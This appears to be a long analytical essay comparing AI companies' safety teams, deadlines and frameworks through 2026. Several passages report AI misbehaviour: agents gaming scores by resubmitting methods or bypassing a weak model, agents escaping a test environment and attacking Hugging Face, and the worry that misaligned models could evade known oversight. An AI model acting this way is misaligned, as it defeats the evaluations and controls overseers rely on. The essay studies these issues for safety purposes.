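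A shorter document for an updated model may be consistent with the framework, under which Google reassesses later versions only if they have improved enough. Google has many models and cannot study them all equally closely. ASAT helped the research group Epoch develop a single measure of overall AI capability, and Shah and Farquhar say the measure helps them decide which models most need an assessment. But a model that reaches an alert threshold has used up some of the safety buffer that Shah relies on, so outsiders would especially want to see the full reasoning for that model.

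Google published far more about Argon. Its report includes sections on independent external testing and on work with other third parties, two of the subjects the lawmakers had wanted more detail on. Zvi approved of publishing a short card alongside a very long report, but he found the report frustrating because it often focused on the wrong details and gave scores without enough information to interpret them. He noticed that Google sometimes compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead. The clearest case was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

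Argon's restricted release, at first only to trusted cyber defenders, is also the best public evidence that safety concerns can delay a Google model. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that Google wanted to strengthen four kinds of safeguard before opening the model to everyone: protection against misuse, protection against malicious instructions hidden in what the model reads, monitoring for misalignment, and the secure environments it runs in. Dragan herself co-wrote a company post about the model's safety, published on 13 October, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

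It is unclear how much of this was due to the safety program. Google had other reasons to be careful, including the US government's interest in powerful cyber models. The Indian Express suggested that Google wanted to avoid the kind of conflict Anthropic had had with Washington, and quoted the company as saying it was taking part in a voluntary government process for access to models before release. Google also said it would make Argon available to everyone else "as soon as possible". A staged release is a much smaller sacrifice than cancelling a model, so it may be an example of the moderately demanding measures that the critic thought leaders would not accept.

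The engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed the long delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro on the company's failure to prioritize coding, so the delay is not evidence of the safety team's influence.

### Weapons and the Pentagon contract

On 4 February 2025, Google published the second version of the Frontier Safety Framework, which ASAT considers a substantial improvement. On the same day, it dropped its promise about weapons and surveillance, one of the company's few firm rules, from its AI Principles.

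Turner (2026) writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that the 2018 principles, which included that rule, led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract that year. Demis Hassabis, who co-wrote the post announcing the rule's removal, later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", because Google had always required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh its harms. Turner replied that people commit to a principle in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. Hassabis may have described the reasoning behind the old rule accurately, but Google had still removed the rule.

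In early 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models, Turner tried to get Google to set its own limits. His 25-page proposal called for human control over targeting and the use of force, and for a ban on using AI to build profiles of people not already under investigation. A review body of seven senior staff would advise on contracts. It could delay a deal by up to ten days but not veto it, and a yearly report to Google's AI staff would disclose any cases where executives overruled the body.

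Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April, and Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to their subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Senior managers had assured Turner that Google would not accept such a deal, but before the end of the month news broke that it had signed. Turner found out from a group chat, and he never received an assessment of his proposal.

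According to press reports that Turner quotes, the contract includes a statement that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the contract gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions, and Google must help adjust the model's safety settings and filters when the government asks.

Turner presents only his side, and he tells readers that they cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations. He also includes evidence against his conclusion. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for drone swarms. Google's official reason was a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records that referred to an internal ethics review before the decision. So a review at Google can apparently stop a project at least sometimes.

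ASAT was not responsible for military contracts, and other leading companies signed similar agreements. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. The case is therefore better evidence of how Google responds to ethical objections under government pressure than of what it would do if ASAT warned that a model was dangerous.

It does, however, affect one of the safeguards in ASAT's plans. Turner argues that any convincing safety case for Gemini would depend heavily on monitoring its chain of thought. Classified systems must be cut off from commercial networks, so Google's staff could not read the model's reasoning there, and he doubts the military has people trained to do it. He is partly guessing at how the system is set up. Losing this monitoring may not matter much for a model too weak to cause a disaster by itself. But if the same arrangement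 applies to later models, a contract the safety team did not control would have removed a protection the team was counting on.

The dispute is also about whether influence needs formal rules. After his attempt to make DeepMind independent failed, Hassabis told Sebastian Mallaby that a company could not count on its governance board to act well in a crisis. He decided it was better to earn Google's trust and be part of the discussion when a safety issue came up. Shah sees his own job similarly, since he also relies on giving good advice to the people who make the decisions.

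Turner objects that someone with a seat at the table faces the same pressures as a board, has money and friendships at stake, and does not have to explain the outcome to anyone. He points out that the Pentagon contract contained no binding concession to the employees who had objected. Turner accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. But if outsiders cannot see any benefit from a seat at the table, they have little reason to find it reassuring.

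Some employees have tried other ways to put pressure on Google. More than 580 of them, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter to Pichai about the contract. In May 2026 a group in London began a campaign for union recognition, which Nolan calls the first formal attempt of its kind at a leading AI laboratory. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service.

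### What Google and Hassabis offered in 2026

By July 2026, Hassabis had proposed a system in which third parties would test the most advanced models. The system could become stricter as risks grew, and could include "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary", according to a passage quoted in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. Jack Clark of Anthropic welcomed the idea, although Hassabis had given few details. The proposal was for the whole industry and did not commit Google to slowing down on its own.

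In Dublin that October, Hassabis played down the year's hacking incidents involving autonomous AI agents but said that AI systems were "not healthy yet", according to Cybernews. He wanted companies to give cyber defenders powerful models before general release so that the defenders could fix weaknesses first, which is close to what Google was doing with Argon. He also asked for secure testing environments and expert advice on containment, again addressing companies and governments in general.

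Pichai made a more formal promise at the end of September, when he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence along with other AI leaders. Hindustan Times reports that the companies pledged to strengthen their internal controls and their monitoring and detection systems. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), adds that the accord covers an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, as NDTV Profit explains in *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026), although President Trump called it "morally binding".

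Google's 2023 White House promise was also voluntary, and its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro led mainly to bad publicity. The new accord could turn out differently if the outside auditors have enough access to notice a broken promise and are free to publish what they find.

Shah would welcome auditors of that kind. He told 80,000 Hours that he wanted outside experts to spend a long time studying a company's practices and then publish their findings, with sensitive parts removed if necessary. When Wiblin compared this to how central banks supervise commercial banks, with specialists in constant contact with them, Shah said it was almost exactly the model he had in mind. Such people would understand the details without the biases of company staff. His one reservation was that many outside evaluators probably could not protect information about weapons of mass destruction as well as Google can.

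Shah was not sure that this was politically possible in the United States at the time. As a substitute, he suggested public scorecards that rate companies on safety, hoping the companies would start to compete for the best score. His favourite was AI Lab Watch, which Zach Stein-Perlman ran alone, in what Shah thought was about half of his working time.

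## Do deadlines help research when nobody knows how much time there is?

Shah favours using auditors and scorecards to judge a company by what it is doing now, while a deadline lets outsiders judge it against what it said it would do. Leike picked four years so that his team's results would arrive in time to be useful, and he accepted that the team would have to answer to the public if it failed.

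### What a date can do

A deadline forces a team to choose among projects. Leike's team could drop any project that would not help by mid-2027. A deadline can also support a request for money or computing power, because the team can tell a reluctant manager which milestone will slip without it. But this only persuades a manager who cares about the milestone. If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI's managers kept refusing the Superalignment team's requests while the four-year goal was still official policy.

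There is better evidence that setting a date can get a company to report on its own progress. In autumn 2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set two new dates. According to The Information, he expected AI systems to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that it had reached the first goal. It also published less flattering figures, including that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI might not have published any of this without a date to meet, although it defined the goal and did the measuring itself.

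Both dates are for AI capabilities. OpenAI wrote in the same report that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors, and it gave no date for finding out. When a company has a deadline for a capability but none for making it safe, safety researchers who need more time look like the cause of the delay.

### Shah's case against fixed commitments

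Shah uses "commitment" to mean a company's written promise to do something and not change its mind. He told Wiblin that such promises can quickly go out of date, and gave pretraining data as an example. Two or three years before their December 2025 interview, people were keen to add more writing about alignment to this data, such as research papers and posts from the forum LessWrong, in the hope of making models better at helping with alignment research.

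By Shah's account, opinion is now close to the opposite, and people would rather filter this writing out. He gave two reasons:

- A model that has read about malicious AI may learn to play that character, and could slip into it after poor training or an unlucky prompt.
- A misaligned model that knows in detail how its developers plan to stop it will find those measures easier to evade.

A company that had promised in 2023 to keep adding alignment writing would now have to break its promise or do something it thought was harmful.

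Wiblin replied that companies also make commitments to protect themselves from later temptation and to let competitors and the public know what to expect. Shah was more sympathetic to broad promises, such as giving qualified outsiders access to models. But he thought a company would manage to get out of any promise if it wanted to.

The pretraining example is a good argument against promising to use a particular method, but a much weaker one against deadlines, because a team with a deadline can still change its methods. The Superalignment team could have switched from adding alignment writing to removing it and kept its mid-2027 deadline. A deadline can also become outdated if AI develops faster or slower than expected, but Leike had said he would change the plan if that happened.

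Shah doubts that promises bind a company, which is a stronger objection to deadlines. OpenAI disbanded the team behind its four-year plan in the first year and did not need anyone else's permission to do so.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that a dangerous AI capability will arrive either early, in year 3, or late, in year 6, and that the chance of an early arrival is 25 per cent. "Protection" means the chance that the available safeguards prevent a disaster when the capability arrives. The numbers are invented to show how the argument works and are not evidence of how safe either company is.

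A four-year plan succeeds with probability p. If it does, it gives protection of 0.9 from the end of year 4. If it fails, or if the capability arrives in year 3, it gives none. A standing program gives 0.4 in year 3 and has improved to 0.6 by year 6. On average:

four-year plan = 0.75 × 0.9 × p = 0.675p

standing program = 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.55

The four-year plan does better only if p is above 0.55 ÷ 0.675, or about 0.81, which is high for a research project that nobody has done before.

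But a team that runs out of time usually has partial results. If the four-year plan still gives protection of 0.3 when the capability comes early or the plan fails, the threshold falls to about 0.56. The threshold also depends heavily on the chance that the capability comes early.

| Chance of early arrival | Protection from an unfinished or failed plan | Four-year plan, on average | Standing program, on average | Plan does better if p is above |
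|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0.675p | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.45p | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.45p | 0.50 | Never |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.3p | 0.50 | 0.67 |

If the plan produces no partial results, it is the worse choice whenever the chance of an early arrival is above about 43 per cent, even if it is certain to succeed by year 4. A team that sets a deadline under this uncertainty should therefore make sure its work is useful before it is finished.

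The example is unfair to Leike's plan in treating its finishing date as fixed. Leike expected AI to do most of the research, so faster progress in AI would also have sped up his team. If the team always finished just before the danger arrived, the bar would be 0.61 instead of 0.81, even with no partial results.

It may also overstate the standing program's value by assuming that its protection improves from 0.4 to 0.6. If protection stays at 0.4 and the chance of early arrival is 25 per cent, the four-year plan needs a p of only 0.59 without partial results and 0.22 with them. So the case for a standing program depends on steady improvement, which is hard for outsiders to check when the program has no milestones.

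Leike's 85 per cent estimate had no deadline, so it cannot be used as p. The play-money market's 15 per cent estimate was for success within four years, and it is below every threshold in the example.

The four-year team still has value when p is low, because a company can run both programs and use whichever safeguards turn out better. The team then adds 0.75 × p × (0.9 − 0.6), or 0.225p, to the protection the standing program provides. At a p of 0.15, this is about three percentage points, which might justify the cost of a small team if the danger is severe enough.

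### What longer horizons did for biologists

In *Incentives and Creativity*, the economists Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) studied what happens when scientists get more time and more freedom to fail by comparing two ways of funding biology research in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit research organisation, typically appoints scientists for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, typically pays for a specific project with defined results, often for three years, and is less forgiving of failure when a scientist applies for more funding.

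The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who generally still needed NIH grants. Because HHMI had not chosen its scientists at random, the researchers gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists, and compared how each group's output changed over time. They also left out 49 people who were too unlike anyone in the other group.

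HHMI's support raised the number of papers its scientists published by about 39 per cent, and the number among the most cited 1 per cent of papers by about 97 per cent. It also led to 35 per cent more flops, papers that did worse than anything the same scientist had published before. Azoulay and colleagues took this as a sign that the scientists were taking more risks. If HHMI had simply picked people who were about to do well, there would be little reason to expect more flops.

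The benefits to HHMI's scientists took four or five years to appear. For the first three years after the appointments, the two groups did about equally well.

These results have caveats. HHMI's scientists had larger budgets and did not publish more papers per dollar. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and points out that HHMI supports a narrow elite, so the approach might not work on a larger scale.

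Even if the effect is real, it does not show that research goes better without deadlines, because HHMI reviews its scientists at the end of every term. About 15 per cent of those in the study lost their appointment at the first review, which was lenient, and 28 per cent of the rest lost it at the second, which depended much more on results. The effect is evidence for long terms and patience with early failure. OpenAI's four-year goal offered both on paper. But according to Kahn's sources, the team had to get its compute through quarterly budget reviews, and OpenAI closed it after ten months, so its actual conditions were harsher than those of an NIH grant.

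The timing probably does not carry over to AI. A biologist may need years to set up a new line of work, while some alignment experiments take less than an hour. Failures matter more in AI safety. A failed biology paper does little harm, so a funder can accept many failures to get a few breakthroughs. An AI company can also accept failures while its researchers are looking for ideas, but not when it relies on a safeguard to prevent a disaster.

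Azoulay and colleagues also cite Lerner and Wulf's study of the heads of corporate research laboratories, a setting closer to Google and OpenAI. Laboratories whose heads received more of their pay in long-term rewards produced more heavily cited patents, while short-term rewards made no visible difference. The correlation may not be causal, because companies with better laboratories may also pay their managers differently.

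Scientists sometimes pursue bold research despite a strict funding deadline. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects, and its reviewers advised him to drop the third, a way of changing chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent nearly all his effort on it anyway. He had strong results within four years, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for work that grew out of it. Without those results, he would have lost his funding when his grant came up for renewal, so the deadline made the project a gamble that more cautious scientists might have refused.

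### Leike's milestones in 2026

Leike's dates for two interim milestones, mid-2025 and mid-2026, have passed. OpenAI had already closed the team, so there is no way to tell from these dates what it would have achieved, but they can still be used to check whether the field as a whole has kept up with his schedule.

Leike wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align an automated researcher. A year later the field had not reached that point, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which Irving co-wrote with others at the UK's AI Security Institute. They call some research tasks "crisp" because people can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof. Others are "fuzzy", with no clear way to score the result. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is consistently wrong, which may include deciding what a test on a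 small model reveals about a much more capable one. Citing a 2025 piece by Leike, they write that researchers have made minimal progress in training AI to do such tasks reliably.

Under OpenAI's plan, the automated researcher should have been mostly done by mid-2026. The strongest evidence that the field was getting close comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), groups of five AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks.

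The agents worked on one kind of behaviour at a time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions. A method did not count if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

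Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the models' original scores and perfect scores. The best methods also helped on a test the agents had not targeted, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal every time, and they needed about six hours on average to get there. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic compares the agents' 85 per cent on deception with an average of 20 per cent for the human proposals, but the agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

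Another experiment closely resembled the key step in Leike's plan, in which one model helps align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one brought the early version to 65 per cent on an automated test of its behaviour. The released version, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

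This result is impressive, but the weaker model was nearly as capable as the other, with the two scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch's index of overall capability. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. Sonnet 5 also worked to raise the score on the same test that measured its success, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive a long period of further reinforcement learning.

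These agents can do the ordinary engineering in Leike's plan and some of the work specific to alignment, since they came up with their own methods. They did no better in 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. But they mostly refined published techniques, and 98 per cent of their methods for correcting sycophancy built on the same one. People chose which behaviours to correct and how to measure them, and Anthropic had concluded from its April experiment that designing good tests was becoming the main bottleneck.

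A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. In Anthropic's April experiment on weak-to-strong training, one agent found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model and had the strong one choose that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified such tricks. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that other systems might.

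At OpenAI, the "research intern" carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. By mid-August 2026, the company's researchers were using about three days of agent work for every day of human work. However, high-level planning made up only a tiny share of the agents' output, and people still set the priorities and judged the results. OpenAI's date for a full automated AI researcher, which it thinks could also work on alignment, is March 2028. That is nearly two years after Leike's date for having most of an automated alignment researcher, and about nine months after his final deadline.

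Leike's plan required a system that people could trust with nearly all of alignment research, and neither company has one. Mid-2027 is still about nine months away, and progress in 2026 has been fast, so it is too early to say that nobody will meet his deadline. But he had planned to spend the final year on superintelligence, and that year has begun without the system that was supposed to do most of the research.

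Experiments may also take longer as the problems get harder. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run lasted half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will appear only when a model has worked on its own for days, so researchers would need many long runs to study them. Alignment research could then fall behind research on capabilities, where success is easier to measure.

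A team could also wrongly believe it had met the deadline. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could produce convincing but badly wrong evidence that a model is safe, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards AI for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones people do not notice. Copies of the same model may also make the same mistakes.

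Several safety tests give less protection if they share a mistaken assumption. Suppose a company runs five tests, and each has a 10 per cent chance of passing a dangerous model. If the tests fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that all five pass it is 1 in 100,000. If they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10. The company would see five good results in either case and might not know which case it was in.

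A deadline could make a team more willing to accept evidence that only looks good enough, especially as time runs out. OpenAI's standard for success, convincing the research community, would give some protection if independent experts had time to look for shared assumptions, but less if AI had produced more evidence than they could read.

### Starting work when a capability appears

Companies can also tie safety measures to what their models can do, as Google DeepMind does in the Frontier Safety Framework. The planners' main difficulty in the worked example was not knowing whether the danger would come in year 3 or year 6. A warning sign in the models could help them find out.

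OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows how quickly such a trigger can work. On 7 August, a date nobody could have chosen in advance, early evidence suggested that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and OpenAI began to require more secure research environments for it. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the training work that OpenAI analysed.

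However, the computing power going to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop, so total use hardly changed. Researchers seem to have moved some of their training and experiments to models without the new restrictions. The trigger limited the risk from one model but did little to slow OpenAI's work overall. A company that wanted more safety research would have had to assign the freed computing power to it.

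Waiting for a trigger can work for a safeguard that engineers can build in a few months, but if the research takes four years, a warning one year ahead comes three years too late. Aligning superintelligence probably needs years of research, so work has to start before any test shows that it is urgent. This is the best argument for Leike's decision to begin in 2023.

For long research like this, a company could borrow from HHMI's system and set dates for reporting progress and having outside experts review it, without promising a solution by any of those dates. This would avoid most of Shah's objections. Researchers could change their methods between reviews, and an early failure would not end the program. The company could still cancel the reviews, but outsiders would notice a missed report more easily than a gradual loss of interest.

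Triggers are also better for deciding when to start work than for deciding when it is finished. Testers can often measure whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, but whether alignment research has made a model safe is a fuzzier question, and people may get it wrong without realising. They can't settle it by setting a date or a capability threshold.

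## Was the deadline what made the difference?

OpenAI's team had a deadline and closed within a year, while Google DeepMind's team has none and is still at work. The deadline could explain why only one team lasted, but so could OpenAI's board crisis or the differences in the teams' computing power, support from senior managers, company finances and ties to products.

### Six possible explanations

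| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| The deadline | A team gets into trouble after missing a milestone or as the date approaches, and teams without a deadline last longer |
| Compute | Teams that need the most chips fail first |
| A protector in senior leadership | A team declines once its protector leaves or loses influence |
| The board crisis | Safety teams are stable before such a crisis, and at companies that never have one |
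| Company size and finances | Safety teams last longer at large companies that do not depend on investors |
| Ties to products | Teams that help with current models outlast teams that study future ones |

A missed target cannot have caused the closure, because the Superalignment team's first milestone was still a year away. The deadline may have done harm indirectly by making a small team depend on a lot of chips and giving managers four years to supply them. But managers chose to refuse the team's requests. If they had supplied the chips, the team could have kept working towards the same date.

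A difference in compute could explain the two outcomes. OpenAI's team ran short of it, while Shah wrote in early 2025 that a lack of compute was not holding back any of ASAT's projects. But OpenAI's managers decided how to divide the company's chips, so the shortage itself needs an explanation.

Either Sutskever's loss of influence or the board crisis could be that explanation, but they are hard to separate because he lost his influence in the crisis. Most of Kahn's sources in 2024 thought the shortage got worse afterwards, which fits both explanations. Google DeepMind had no such crisis, and Legg, whom the team named as ASAT's sponsor in 2025, was still at the company in autumn 2026. Hassabis stopped running the laboratory only in August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether his move will harm ASAT.

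OpenAI said in May 2024 that it was integrating the superalignment team's work more deeply with its other research, and that this had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, the change began before Sutskever and Leike announced that they were leaving, so their departures did not start it. But Kahn reports that OpenAI told the remaining staff about the closure only after Leike had resigned. The company also had an interest in making the closure look planned.

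The companies' finances also fit the basic contrast. Google could pay for safety research from the profits of its other businesses, while OpenAI needed investors to help pay for its chips. But a rich company does not necessarily spend generously on its safety team, and Wiblin found that Google DeepMind was hiring less than OpenAI or Anthropic.

DeepMind had a safety team for years before Gemini existed, and ASAT at first kept away from Gemini's day-to-day priorities. Working with the Gemini teams may protect ASAT now, but it cannot explain how DeepMind's safety program survived before that work began.

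### OpenAI's later safety teams

Since 2024 OpenAI has closed or rearranged other safety teams that had no four-year deadline.

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team and advised the company's executives and board on how prepared the company and the world were for more capable AI. He left in October 2024, after more than six years. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he wanted to be more independent, publish more freely and work on problems that affect the whole industry. He thought no leading AI company was ready for AGI, and did not expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree. He still recommended OpenAI as a place to work.

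OpenAI moved the team's economists under its new chief economist and spread the other members among existing teams. Brundage's reasons for leaving don't explain why OpenAI broke up the team instead of finding it a new leader.

Some of the team's projects went to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam that Sam Altman had announced on 25 September 2024. The new team lasted about 16 months. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist". According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation and said the members were doing similar work in their new roles. Achiam had left the company by mid-August.

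OpenAI described Mission Alignment as a support function that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. Despite its name, it was not a smaller version of the Superalignment team. Mission Alignment's closure is evidence of how readily OpenAI rearranges small teams, but not of how it treats technical research on alignment.

The Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks, is a closer parallel, but OpenAI disputes what happened to it. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI told the technology site TNW that it had not disbanded the team. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that both sides agree that separate leaders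 within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological risks and cybersecurity. They disagree about whether this still counts as a team.

OpenAI also merged its safety and research organisations that July. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports that the safety teams came under Mia Glaese, who now leads both safety and research, and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. According to TNW, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. By mid-August the company had also lost its head of ethics and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of its safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

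These cases suggest that OpenAI's safety teams were not secure even without a deadline. They also make the 2023 board crisis seem less important, because OpenAI was still reorganizing its safety work more than two years later, when its chief executive's position was no longer in doubt. A shortage of chips is unlikely to explain why AGI Readiness or Mission Alignment ended, since policy and communication work needs few chips.

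OpenAI also changed the Preparedness team, even though the team's work was useful for current products and its assessments bore directly on whether the company could release a model. The changes came despite greater revenue, and pressure from an expected stock market listing may have encouraged them. Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

The protector explanation fits better, but only for AGI Readiness, which OpenAI broke up when its leader left. It doesn't fit Mission Alignment, because OpenAI kept that team's leader, gave him a new title and moved his staff elsewhere.

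People left other safety teams too. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by late August 2024. That figure probably includes members of the Superalignment team, so it is not separate evidence, but it suggests the problem went beyond one team's schedule.

There is a reasonable case for breaking up a central safety team. TNW notes that such a team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, and that specialists who sit with the engineers may get problems fixed more easily. Google has also spread its safety work across many teams but kept ASAT as a central group, so some people's main job is still to think about the risks from future models.

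### Anthropic's standing team and its dated goals

Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, the month he left OpenAI, to work on its Alignment Science team, which has no end date. In 2026, Anthropic was using groups of Claude agents to run alignment experiments, which is close to the first half of the plan he made at OpenAI.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic is much younger than Google, sells access to its models and has relied on investors, so these conditions alone do not doom alignment research. Anthropic has had no crisis like OpenAI's, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued publicly for more safety research, which fits the protector explanation. But Leike's new team there also has no four-year deadline, so the case fits the deadline explanation equally well.

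Anthropic has, however, set dates for some safety work. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's goal was therefore more ambitious than his forecast. He wanted to hurry because he thought extremely capable AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

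When Amodei wrote this, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features, the patterns that correspond to concepts, in a medium-sized Claude model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would mean the company had found at most about 3 per cent. Anthropic had found them using sparse autoencoders, the technique that ASAT turned away from the same year.

Anthropic's use of interpretability has grown since then. By October 2026, all of its recent system cards, the reports it publishes on new models, included evidence from interpretability, and Anthropic called the method an important part of how it assesses alignment. This is progress, but interpretability could be useful in every assessment and still miss most of the problems.

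Nobody can directly check whether the goal has been met, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems. Researchers can instead plant a flaw in a model and see who finds it. Amodei describes an exercise like this, in which several teams worked out what was wrong with a model, some of them using interpretability tools. Repeating the exercise with many flaws would give a success rate. But planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise in training, so even a high success rate would not prove that the goal had been met.

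Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap has a wider set of dated goals. The company introduced it with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic hopes the dates will act as a "forcing function", pushing departments with different managers to work together. It keeps a public record of changes, which makes it possible to see what became of several goals by 19 October 2026:

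- Anthropic finished its red-teaming goal before the target date of 1 January 2027. It had an automated system attack its safeguards against biological weapons and compared the results with attacks by people competing for prizes. The system did at least as well as the best person in all 24 comparisons and better in 23.
- It moved the date for the first phase of two experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September 2026, because it had put the resources into more urgent security work. It later said it had "broadly achieved" this phase, although it had done little on physical security.
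- It retired its alignment goal, which was about making sure that Claude follows its constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave.

Anthropic had done much of what the alignment goal required, but it had tested its arguments for Claude's alignment less extensively than it intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data, because those checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The company said it needed more time to think about which alignment goals would be most effective. In the meantime, its only remaining commitment is to publish updates to the constitution within 90 days of using a model trained on them.

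The remaining goals with dates concern security, misuse, internal monitoring and policy. This is not surprising, because it is easier to tell whether a company has finished a security system than whether its model is aligned. But Anthropic thinks AI could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it could reach that point without a dated goal for alignment itself.

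Anthropic's experience shows that deadlines need not endanger a safety program. The company missed one deadline and dropped another goal without ending the work behind them. But its deadlines apply to individual projects, so a failed project does not call the whole program into question. OpenAI built a team around a single goal, which Anthropic has not done.

### OpenAI's dates for automated research

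OpenAI's later dates were for capabilities: September 2026 for an automated research intern and March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, Altman called the dates only "plausible" when he announced them in an October 2025 livestream, but OpenAI later treated both as goals and said it had met the first.

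The most informative comparison is probably between the superalignment plan and OpenAI's effort to automate research, because both were at the same company and had target dates. OpenAI's leaders treated automated research as central to the company's work and put very large amounts of compute into it. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using over $7,000 worth. The Superalignment team's goal was just as public, but the team had trouble getting the chips it needed.

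The comparison is imperfect because the research intern was a much easier goal, and OpenAI set its date less than a year ahead. More capable agents also help the company build products, while the benefits of aligning a future superintelligence are harder to sell. Even so, OpenAI can support a dated research goal when its leaders want the result. This makes the deadline a weak explanation for the Superalignment team's end, and makes it more likely that the team lacked support from the people who controlled the chips. They could have been reluctant because of the board crisis, commercial pressure or doubts about the research.

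The March 2028 goal overlaps with Leike's old plan, since OpenAI hopes an automated researcher will also make progress on alignment and help build defences against dangerous AI. The company has promised to slow down or stop if it cannot adequately safeguard a system.

OpenAI acted on this promise in the summer of 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it made its research environments more secure and extended monitoring. It also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists later posts on detecting misalignment in its most capable models (29 October) and on a new way to track and stop AI workloads (9 November).

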